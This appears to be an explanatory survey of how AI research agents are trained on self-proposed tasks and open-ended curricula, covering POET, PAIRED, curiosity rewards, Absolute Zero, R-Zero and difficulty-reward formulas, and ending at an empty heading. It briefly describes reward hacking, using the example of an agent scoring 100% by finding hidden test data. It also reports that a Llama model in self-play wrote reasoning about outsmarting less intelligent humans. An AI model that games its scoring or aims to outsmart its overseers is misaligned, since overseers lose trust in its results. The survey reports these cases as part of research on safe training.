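# Self-proposed research tasks and open-ended curricula for training research agents

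## What it means for a research agent to set its own practice

A research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. It works in a loop, using its tools to search the literature, write code or start programs, then reading the results and deciding what to do next. Such agents can already do a lot with little direction. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a whole field, computing tools and a standing instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months.

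Agents gain such skills partly by practicing on problems, which at first were written by people. In a growing body of work, models write the problems too, so that an agent, or a copy of it, supplies its own curriculum, the sequence or mix of tasks on which it trains. The idea predates language-model agents. POET, a 2019 system, evolved simulated environments alongside the agents that had to cope with them. Researchers disagree about what an agent would learn this way beyond solving the problems it practices on. It might acquire research judgment, meaning skill in deciding which problems, methods and experiments to pursue when the choice isn't scored. Or its practice might drift toward tasks that are easy to learn and score.

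### The parts of a practice task

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method requires a task and a trustworthy score, but no worked solution.

A research agent works on a task inside an environment, a runnable setting that holds everything the agent needs and determines what its actions do. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) represents a machine-learning task as T = (q, d, C, V), where q is the problem statement, d is the dataset, C is the starting code, which includes a first working solution, and V is a program that gives any submission a single numeric score. The agent may submit several times within its budget, and its result is its best score.

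Suppose a company's help desk wants software to sort incoming messages into ten categories, such as billing, deliveries and lost passwords. The goal in the problem statement is a more accurate text classifier. The dataset holds 20,000 old messages, each labeled with a category by staff. The starting code trains a simple classifier that sorts 80% of messages correctly. The scoring program runs the agent's classifier on 2,000 messages the agent never sees and returns the percentage it gets right. The agent has one hour on one graphics processor (GPU). Without that limit, it could raise the score by using more computation instead of finding a better idea, and two attempts would be hard to compare.

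Each of the 242 training tasks in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives an agent 60 minutes on one-seventh of a data-centre GPU to reproduce one results figure from a well-known paper, with that figure blacked out. The technology outlet VentureBeat describes a shorter cycle in autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent edits a training script, runs it for about five minutes, and keeps the change only if the trained model's error falls. One overnight run completed 126 such experiments.

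Much of the difficulty lies in the scoring program. For a post published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments, and the interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task. A help-desk agent that found the 2,000 test messages in a forgotten folder could score 100% and learn nothing about classifying text.

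### Proposer, solver and verifier

Once tasks have these parts, a model can write them. In this kind of self-play, a proposer makes up a task, a solver attempts it, and a program called the verifier checks or scores the attempt. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model is both proposer and solver, and the verifier is a Python interpreter.

In one type of self-proposed task, a single model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to confirm that the task works and to get the correct output. The solver sees the program and the input and tries several times to predict the output, and Python checks each prediction. The solver earns reward for correct predictions, while the proposer earns reward for tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. Both rewards update the model.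 The new task joins a store of earlier ones, and in the next round the proposer sees a few tasks from that store and is instructed to write something different.

Here, running Python is a quick way to check whether a proposed task makes sense and to find its right answer. Both are harder for research tasks. Suppose the proposer changes the help-desk task so that only 500 of the old messages carry a category. It must cut the dataset, adapt the starting code and check that the scoring program still runs, and a single trial takes an hour. Results are higher or lower percentages rather than right or wrong answers, so someone or something has to choose a threshold for success, say 75%. If every attempt falls short, the solve rate is zero, and nothing in the loop shows whether the task is hard or impossible. For the same reason, one of the environment builders who spoke to Barber and Denain distrusted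 tasks with a zero pass rate unless a second person had solved them blind.

### Three degrees of self-direction

"Self-directed" covers several different things, and much confusion about research agents comes from running them together.

An agent solving a problem that somebody else has set still makes many choices. The help-desk agent decides which kind of classifier to try, which experiment to run next and when to give up on an approach, but it doesn't choose the goal or how its work is scored.

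An agent may also make variants of given problems, or write more problems of a given kind. It could ask for the same classifier with fewer examples, a smaller budget or messages in two languages. In Evol-Instruct, one of the methods surveyed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites seed instructions to add harder constraints or new topics. The self-play of Zhao and colleagues needs no human-written problems, but it belongs in this category because people chose the three types of task and the Python verifier, and the proposer never has to consider whether anyone would want the answer.

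Finally, an agent may decide which questions are worth asking. While reading the help-desk messages, it might notice that a third come from customers who cannot understand their invoices, and ask whether a clearer invoice would help more than any classifier. Nobody assigned this question, and the scoring program would give the agent no credit for it.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between answering given questions and coming up with good ones. They say several systems presented as open-ended discovery choose their own subgoals within a frame that people set. They place AutoDiscovery closest to originating its own questions. It chooses what to investigate without a stated research goal, but only within datasets that people supply.

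The distinction matters for reading claims about how much research AI now directs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a range from operational decisions in service of a human goal to independent choice of research directions. It also cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and works fully autonomously in no measured part of it. The 26% is an aggregate share that does not show how much of the work Claude leads included choosing the question.

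### Why people want self-made tasks

Human-written research tasks are few and expensive. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a single training task, of any kind, at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible for unusually complex software work. Machines can make tasks far more cheaply. An automatic pipeline produced the replication tasks mentioned above, turning 100 papers into more than 300 tasks. In the longer term, Zhao and colleagues add, a system that came to exceed human ability might have little left to learn from human-written problems.

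The scientific literature is limited as a free source of training material because papers leave out much of how the research was done. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, use the term "Storytelling Tax" for the loss of failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and reasons for changing course when research is written up as a straight story. They estimated the cost of these missing records from 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Papers also omit ordinary details. A set of 23 conference papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them.

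Some evidence suggests that the missing failures would be useful. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) had agents study a recently introduced pair of coupled wave equations and gave some of them written records of earlier attempts. Agents without records solved none of three new problems, agents with records of successes solved one, and agents with records of failures solved all three. The test covered only three problems, and the records went into the agents' instructions, not their training. Liu and colleagues found that a record of failed attempts sped agents up but could keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the record.

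An agent that practises in a runnable environment can make its own mistakes and see the consequences, which it can't do by studying an archive of papers. But the failures it sees are failed solutions. A human researcher can also learn from spending a year on a question that turns out not to matter, and an agent can't learn this from a training loop that scores each attempt within an hour.

### Learnability and importance

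Learnability is how much the solver can currently gain from practising a task. Training loops usually estimate it from the solve rate, because a common algorithm makes several attempts at one task and credits each attempt by how far its score is from the group's average. Suppose the help-desk agent makes eight attempts, and an attempt scores 1 if it reaches 85% accuracy and 0 otherwise. If three succeed, the average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below, and training can favour what the successful attempts did. If all eight succeed, or none does, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Practitioners therefore look for tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one person described dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%.

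A task's importance is how much its answer would matter to knowledge or practical use beyond the training loop. It does not depend on the solver, so a task can go from hopeless to learnable to trivial during training without its importance changing.

In the help desk example, a task's learnability can differ widely from its usefulness. Suppose the proposer deletes every letter "e" from the messages and asks for the best classifier of what remains. The solver might reach the threshold in four attempts out of ten, which makes the task highly learnable, but the result would be useless. Answering the invoice question, by contrast, might remove a third of the help desk's work, but the environment has no data on invoices and no program that could score a reply, so by the loop's measure there is nothing to learn from it.

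An unimportant task can still be good practice, as scales are for pianists. An agent that practices on text with missing letters may get better at handling all kinds of damaged text. But a proposer rewarded only for solve rates gets the same credit for the missing-letters task as for a useful problem of equal difficulty, so its training doesn't teach it to prefer the useful one.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls a system open-ended, from an observer's standpoint, if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to that observer. Interestingness enters this definition only through the observer's choice of loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is, so whoever picks that function decides in advance what counts as interesting.

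### The hope and the worry

Evidence of transfer, in which skill carries over to tasks outside the training, gives some reason to hope that practice will build judgment. Zhao and colleagues trained two models only on code puzzles the models had invented, and their scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on expert-chosen coding problems gained 0.65 on average. Practice on invented experiments might likewise improve more than the ability to run them. Much of research judgment consists of expectations: which change is likely to help, which result looks too good, when an approach has stopped working. An agent could plausibly acquire these by running thousands of small studies and seeing the results. But code and mathematics both have checkable answers, so the transfer result does not show that practice would improve an agent's choice of problems.

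Scored practice may teach an agent to ignore whatever isn't scored. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, connect this risk to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. They cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. Those scientists chose their own problems, so the figure bears only indirectly on agents that choose theirs. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) provide more direct evidence. In five runs, they set their own questions, chose them partly for feasibility, and tended to use a small set of well-documented data sources. Neither study shows that self-made practice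 causes this narrowing, because the agents had not been trained on tasks they made themselves.

Evidence on current agents' judgment is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled the engineering without help, and experts found their first hypotheses cogent and interesting. But when experiments refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new direction, and they misjudged which parts of a question would make a compelling paper.

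How a research agent should practice depends partly on whether choosing problems is a separate skill from solving them. Bisht and colleagues hold that the two differ in kind, because choosing requires weighing significance, tractability, a community's needs and available resources in ways that are hard to specify formally. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) makes the related argument that many research problems are ill-structured, so someone has to formulate them before work on a solution can begin. If so, more practice on ready-made tasks will make agents better at solving problems but not at choosing them. The opposing view is that choosing well is mostly accumulated experience of what works, which agents can gain through practice. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits human scientists with an advantage in finding questions that are "important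 rather than merely tractable", a distinction that suggests both views could be partly true. Practice gives an agent constant feedback on whether a problem is tractable, but feedback on whether it is important has to come from another source or from a quite different training loop.

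## Inventing problems and solutions together

Long before language models, researchers in reinforcement learning wanted agents that could learn without anyone scoring them. An agent in a large world may act for a very long time before it earns a first reward to learn from. Artificial curiosity has the agent reward itself for meeting something new. Later systems that invent whole tasks build on the same idea and share its main difficulty, which is that a simple measure of what an agent can learn from may easily reward experiences that teach it nothing.

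### Rewarding surprise, then progress

The simplest form of curiosity is a reward for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is −log p(next observation | current observation, action), which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Familiar places become predictable and stop giving reward, so the agent moves on.

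Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of the curious agent outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games without ever seeing the score. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game emulator broke down. Burda and colleagues suspect that game design partly explains the agent's scores, because designers arrange levels so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. In Breakout, for instance, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, so seeking the unpredictable also raises the score. In a few games, where the score had little to do with novelty, the curious agent did worse than random play.

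Surprise fails as a guide wherever the world contains pure noise, because even a perfect model can't predict random events, so the reward for surprise never runs out. This is called the noisy TV problem, after the standard example of an agent that finds a television showing random channels and never leaves. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only at the goal never reached it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after a long enough run.

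*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) addressed this problem by rewarding the change in how reliable the model's predictions were. This quantity, now called learning progress, is the model's error before the agent learns from an observation minus its error afterwards. The error stays high for a television and low for a familiar corridor, so neither produces a reward. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) illustrates the same two extremes with an agent that sits in the dark and an agent that stares at a screen of white noise. It counts both experiences as uninteresting because the first agent has nothing left to learn and the second could never learn anything from the noise.

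*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared the surprise and learning-progress rewards in a grid world of 900 cells. Half of the cells gave predictable observations, and the other half showed 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps with the surprise reward, the agent's model had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. The best possible guess at random bits has an error of 7.07, so the agent had learned almost nothing about the predictable cells. With the learning-progress reward, the error was 2.94.

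Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error, however, because it takes two estimates of the same thing at different times, and each is noisy. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system in which a language model refines written hypotheses about its surroundings. Plain prediction error worked best in that system, and the learning-progress version did worse because of problems with the estimates.

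### PowerPlay

A curious agent decides where to look in a world that someone else has built. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that also invents its tasks. Ordinary search takes a fixed problem and looks for a solution. PowerPlay searches for a pair, consisting of a new task and a modified version of the solver, and accepts the pair only if it can demonstrate that

1. the old solver cannot do the new task,
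2. the modified solver can, and
3. the modified solver can still do every task accepted so far.

PowerPlay accepts the first pair of new task and modified solver that passes its tests, then starts the search again from that solver. The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. A new task may also be an old one under a tighter limit on time or memory, so the system can make progress by becoming more efficient. Much of the computing goes into checking that the modified solver can still do the earlier tasks, since every change could damage an earlier skill.

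Schmidhuber acknowledged that PowerPlay's search is greedy, so a long run of easy discoveries can delay harder ones until the easy ones run out. He also noted that one can always design outside tasks that gain nothing from practice on self-made ones, and that such practice may even slow the search for a solution. He proposed inserting outside tasks at regular intervals to steer the system in a useful direction. He also mentions the complaint that scientists often invent problems to suit their methods, and presents PowerPlay as a formal version of that habit. The habit is closely related to the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to study instead of what matters.

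### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) showed that a system can invent problems and solutions together in a simulated physical world. It was applied to a two-legged robot that walks from left to right across an obstacle course, with a small neural network controlling its hips and knees. The robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

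POET keeps a population of environments, 20 in the main experiments, and gives each one its own agent. Each environment is a short list of numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat environment and one agent, a network with random weights. It then repeatedly creates environments, trains agents and moves agents between environments.

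POET creates new environments by mutating old ones. Once an agent scores 200 or more on its course, the course may become a parent. POET copies it and raises or lowers some of its parameters by a fixed step, which might make the gaps a little wider or the stumps a little lower. It can produce 512 children at a time, and most of them are useless, so POET then applies two checks.

POET first applies a minimal criterion, keeping a child environment only if a copy of its parent's agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score suggests that the environment is too hard to learn from, and a higher one that the agent has little left to learn there. POET then ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's list of numbers and the lists of the five most similar environments, past or present. It admits the most novel children first, but before admitting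 one, it also tests the other agents on it and drops the child if it is too easy for any of them. When the population is full, POET removes the oldest environments to make room.

Training uses evolution strategies, a method that runs many slightly altered copies of a network (512 here) and shifts the weights toward the alterations that scored well. Each agent trains only on its own course.

POET regularly tries to transfer every agent to every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If the transferred agent outscores the course's current agent, a copy of it takes over. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a half-kneeling posture, which worked well enough. POET then created a child course with small stumps, where a kneeling walker kept stumbling, and over several hundred cycles the child course's agent learned to stand up and jump.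 POET copied this agent back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The original kneeling agent reached 309 with the same amount of further training. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling agent alone on flat ground for 3,000 cycles, and it never stood up.

### What the walking robots showed

To find out whether the detours mattered, Wang and colleagues took hard courses that POET had made and solved, and trained new agents directly on them with the same training method, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while success required 230. These agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The best scores were similarly low on a steep staircase (24.0) and on a course that mixed gaps with stumps (19.2).

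A tougher comparison used a conventional curriculum that began on flat ground and made the obstacles harder, moving toward a chosen POET course, each time the agent scored well enough. It had the same training budget as POET. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group. They concluded that useful intermediate problems are hard to identify in advance, and that a system does better to keep many lines of practice going and test for unexpected benefits.

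The comparison favours POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. The experiments show that POET can solve courses that direct training can't, but not that it would solve a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET doesn't guarantee this. Reaching a chosen target matters more than outperforming direct training for anyone who wants a research agent to become good at a particular kind of research.

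### Measuring novelty without a list of features

The original POET compared courses using only a few numbers that its designers had chosen to describe them. This measure would not work for a different kind of task, and the numbers limited which courses POET could build. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) addressed both limits.

POET's new measure of novelty compares how agents rank in different environments. POET runs all its current and past agents in each environment, clips extremely low or high scores, and ranks the agents. Two environments count as similar if they put the agents in a similar order. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps, so the stumps count as a different kind of challenge. The calculation uses only the agents' scores, so it could apply to any domain where agents receive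 scores. On the old courses, it produced the same variety as the hand-made measure but needed about 82% more computation.

With this measure, the terrain no longer had to come from a fixed set of options. In *Enhanced POET*, a second small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add nodes and connections to this network, and the terrain becomes more intricate as the network grows.

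Wang and colleagues also measured whether the system was still inventing new challenges. They counted the environments that passed the minimal criterion against every agent from the whole run and that the system eventually solved. Variations on old challenges don't count, because some earlier agent already finds them easy, and neither do impossible courses. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 cycles, when it had used up its few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version's count was still rising at 60,000 cycles, a run that took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Direct training and step-by-step curricula again solved many of the early courses and did far worse on the later ones.

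The new measure identifies challenges that separate agents, but those challenges may not be worth meeting. In the help-desk example, a task with every letter "e" deleted could completely reorder the ranking of a set of text classifiers, so it would count as very novel.

### PAIRED and regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) criticized POET for relying on hand-chosen score limits and wasting computation on environments it discards. They wanted the reward itself to determine the right difficulty.

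Two simpler schemes show why that is hard. If a program places obstacles at random, it almost never produces anything as structured as a maze. If a program earns reward whenever the agent fails, it soon learns to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, adds a second agent. An environment builder designs a maze, and both agents attempt it. One is the protagonist, the agent that the training is meant to improve, and the other is the antagonist, which shares the builder's reward. That reward is the protagonist's regret:

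regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with a deduction for slow routes. The regret is 0 in a sealed maze, where both agents score 0, and in an empty room, where both score 0.9. If a maze has one awkward corner that the antagonist handles for a score of 0.8 while the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.8. If the antagonist solves a much longer maze slowly and scores 0.5, the regret can't exceed 0.5. The builder does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, so the mazes have to become harder as the protagonist improves.

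Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on unseen mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one difficult maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained against a builder that only tried to defeat them managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. These rates are low, but unlike the walking-robot experiments, the tests measured performance on problems from outside the training process.

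Regret depends on how capable the antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a maze, the regret is zero whether or not the maze is solvable. A solve rate of zero is ambiguous in the same way, and this ambiguity would be common in research tasks, where many good problems are too hard for every available solver.

### A language model writes the environments

POET and PAIRED could change only the quantities that their designers had exposed, such as the height of a stump or the position of a wall. A language model can write an environment as a program, which allows much larger changes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses this approach to train an agent for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight their way down a dungeon. Each skill depends on earlier ones, and agents tend to improve quickly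 and then stall.

The DiCode system keeps an archive of levels along with the agent's recent success rate on each. Each cycle starts with a parent level that the agent now solves at least half the time, but whose existing variants have all proved too hard. DiCode chooses among such parents using a learnability score that is highest when the agent succeeds about half the time. A language model receives a description of the parent and statistics on what the agent can and can't do. It writes a description of a new level and then Python code that sets the map, the starting equipment, some of the rules (such as how much damage a blow does) and the goal. A short trial run filters out code that crashes. The agent always does one fifth of its training in the real game.

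In one lineage, an early level provided workstations and good equipment so that the agent could practise making iron armour. Once the agent became competent, the model wrote a child level with a larger goal and none of those aids. The agent's success rate on its training levels stayed near 50% throughout the run.

After two billion steps, DiCode's agents reached a mean score of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds, against 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum. The gap was widest on skills needed late in the game. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated two kinds of late enemy in 15% and 11% of episodes, compared with 0% for every other method.

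Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find where the gain came from. When the language model had no information about the agent's abilities, training on its levels worked no better than training without a curriculum (41.12). When the model could choose the goal but not reshape the world, the score was 42.82. Smaller language models wrote less useful levels. With parents picked at random, the average stayed fairly high at 46.44, but success against the two late enemies fell below 1%.

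Mitsides and colleagues also had to give the agent a large bonus for meeting a level's goal. Without it, the agent collected the game's easy rewards instead, and the language model couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent wasn't attempting. Proposers of research tasks could have the same difficulty, because a low score may mean that the solver never tried the intended problem.

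This system has a version of the noisy TV problem. A level whose outcome depends on luck can stay at a 50% success rate forever, so it always looks highly learnable, and the system keeps choosing it while the agent learns nothing. Mitsides and colleagues suggest the remedy from 1991, which is to reward the change in success rate. They list as an open problem how to tell a useful stepping stone from a distraction.

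### Who decides what to investigate

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, went back to this tradition to ask which language-model agents deserve to be called curious. They set out five commitments:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses its actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
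4. The improvement lasts beyond the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once.
5. In open-ended settings, the agent itself originates what to investigate.

They illustrate the first four with an agent studying a new material. It holds competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show if each one were true, runs the experiment that best tells them apart, and carries the revised hypotheses into the next round. They describe an agent that generates many varied hypotheses and tests them in no particular order as only sampling.

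The definition excludes much of what is called curiosity. Some training methods reward a language model for unusual wording, which measures its output rather than its understanding of the world. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't qualify either, because the weights change between episodes, too late to affect what the agent does next. A language model's predictions do improve as its context fills up, with no change in weights, and Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this could meet the first two commitments. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that the gains vanish when the observations drop out of the context.

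The fifth commitment is the one that bears on research judgment. An agent that designs clever experiments on someone else's question can meet the other four, but to meet the fifth it would have to come up with what to predict, and perhaps its own benchmark or field of inquiry. Amayuelas and colleagues found no current system that fully meets the fifth. They offer behavioural tests for the first four, such as erasing an agent's context and checking whether its predictions stay accurate, but none for the fifth.

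Although POET was inventive, it had little control over its problems by this standard. Wang and colleagues chose the types of obstacle, set a maximum for each, fixed the robot's body and wrote the scoring rule. They noted in 2019 that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. In 2020 they replaced the fixed obstacle types with terrain generated by neural networks, but every environment still tested whether the same robot could cross a stretch of ground, and they expected that these environments would eventually run out too. PAIRED's builder placed blocks in a grid. DiCode's language model had far more freedom, but it still wrote levels for one game engine to raise the score in one game.

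Within those limits, the systems compared problems by difficulty, novelty or regret, none of which measures how much a solution would be worth. POET could determine that a wide gap was a better next exercise than a narrow one, but not whether the robot should learn to carry something instead. Wang and colleagues answer the objection that POET is a near-random walk through problems by pointing out that the robots learned to cross ground like dried lava and to brace for a landing after a long fall, skills they call meaningful. That judgment is reasonable, but people made it, and their choice of walking as the domain had already largely ensured that the skills would be meaningful.

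More freedom to invent problems would not give an agent the judgment it lacks about which ones are worth pursuing. Some later systems add that judgment from outside, as OMNI does by using a language model to filter tasks for what people would find interesting. PowerPlay has no such filter. Amayuelas and colleagues credit it with extending curiosity to agents that generate their own questions, and in principle it can draw on every task that a computer can describe. But Schmidhuber says that one of the first tasks it accepts might be copying an input to the output.

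## Rewarding a proposer for tasks of the right difficulty

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues used one language model as both proposer and solver. They gave it one example task, a Python function that returns its input, and the model wrote all the later tasks itself. To encourage useful tasks, they rewarded the proposer based on how often the solver succeeded. Other self-play systems do this with different formulas, and the choice of formula affects what the solver practises.

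### Three kinds of task from one program

Every Absolute Zero task starts from a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Take a function that drops the even numbers from a list and adds up the rest, so that [3, 4, 5] gives 8. A function like this can produce three kinds of task:

1. In deduction, the kind of task described earlier, the solver predicts the 8 from the function and the list.
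2. In abduction, the solver sees the function and the 8 and has to find an input that produces it. Python runs the function on the solver's guess, so [1, 7] also counts as correct.
3. In induction, the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the function. Python tests the answer on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

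The proposer writes abduction and deduction tasks in the same way. For induction, it takes a program from the store of earlier tasks and writes new inputs and a description. Running the program in Python produces the outputs.

The system checks that a proposed program runs, avoids a list of banned modules (some of which could damage the computer), and gives the same output when run twice. The last check keeps the verifier simple but rules out any program whose result depends on chance. This usually excludes training a text classifier, because the random starting weights change the result slightly each time.

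### What the proposer and solver earn

The solver attempts each new task eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Among tasks that earn the proposer a reward, harder ones earn more. The proposer loses a point if its task fails Python's checks. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, loses half a point for a wrong one and loses a full point for a badly formatted one. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of task, because an induction proposal and a deduction attempt have little in common. Valid tasks join the store whether or not they earned a reward, so the difficulty reward doesn't filter the store and only changes what the proposer is likely to write next.

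Zhao and colleagues trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters this way, and its average over coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-written problems, scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, the strongest model trained on human-written problems did better, scoring 45.8 against 39.1 for the Absolute Zero model. Larger models gained more from self-play, 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. A model from a different family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written mathematics problems. Some of the Llama model's written reasoning was about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that training on self-made tasks still needs human oversight.

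The difficulty reward explains only a small part of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, so that the current model wrote tasks on request, the average fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding earlier tasks from the proposer lowered it by 3.0 points, and practising deduction alone lowered it by 3.5. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison and found that the 1 − s reward added 1.9 points on coding tests, but on mathematics a single run that trained only the solver scored 0.3 points higher. Most of the benefit seems to come from practice on varied programs with reliable answers.

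### R-Zero and the majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python interpreter. They started with two copies of one model, trained the first as a proposer and the second as a solver, and had the proposer write mathematics questions. Nothing in the system knows the answers. Instead, the solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The solve rate is then the share of answers that agree with the majority, and the proposer's reward is

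1 − |2s − 1|

The proposer's reward for difficulty is 1 when half of the solver's answers agree and falls linearly to 0 when none or all of them do. The system subtracts a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. It then draws 8,000 questions from the proposer, keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and trains the solver to give the majority answer.

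R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.9, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.4. With an untrained proposer, R-Zero reached 45.0, so training the proposer accounted for most of the gain. This training mattered less for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 53.7 with a trained proposer and 52.1 with an untrained one.

Agreement among attempts is a weak substitute for a correct answer. If six of the ten attempts make the same mistake, the system records a solve rate of 60% and trains the solver to repeat the mistake. Scores rose at first but fell after a few rounds in models of every size.

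### Two rules for difficulty

A second common rule scores a task by p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate (s in Absolute Zero). The table shows the reward each rule gives for a task that the solver attempts eight times.

| Successes in 8 attempts | 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero | p(1 − p) | 1 − \|2s − 1\|, as in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
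| 7 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 1 − s rule, the reward for a task that the solver completed once in eight attempts is seven times the reward for a task it completed seven times. Under p(1 − p), the two tasks get the same reward, and a task with four successes gets more than either. The R-Zero rule ranks tasks in the same order as p(1 − p), but its reward drops more steeply on both sides of a success rate of one half.

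*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies p(1 − p) as an estimate of expected improvement. The solver needs some successes to learn from, and p is the chance of getting one. 1 − p is how far the solver can still improve. The product also measures how much scores vary within a group of attempts. In the earlier example with three successes in eight, each success was 0.625 above the average and each failure 0.375 below it. The squared differences average 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234.

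The argument for 1 − s is that a task the solver rarely completes leaves the most room to improve. That holds only if the solver can learn the task, and eight attempts are weak evidence of this. If the solver's true success rate on a task is 2%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is still about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). In nearly all of those cases there is exactly one success, and the proposer receives 0.875, the highest reward available, which teaches it to write tasks that the solver fails 49 times in 50.

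The error can also go the other way. A task with a true solve rate of 10% has a 43% chance of producing no success in eight attempts, in which case the proposer gets no reward, just as it would for an impossible task.

Because of this noise, the number of attempts affects how hard the tasks become. For a task with true solve rate s, the average Absolute Zero reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸, where the subtracted term is the probability that all eight attempts fail. This average is highest when s is about 26%. With 100 attempts per task instead of eight, it would be highest when s is about 4.5%. Under the p(1 − p) rule, the average reward is highest at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

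### Practising what the agent has already mastered

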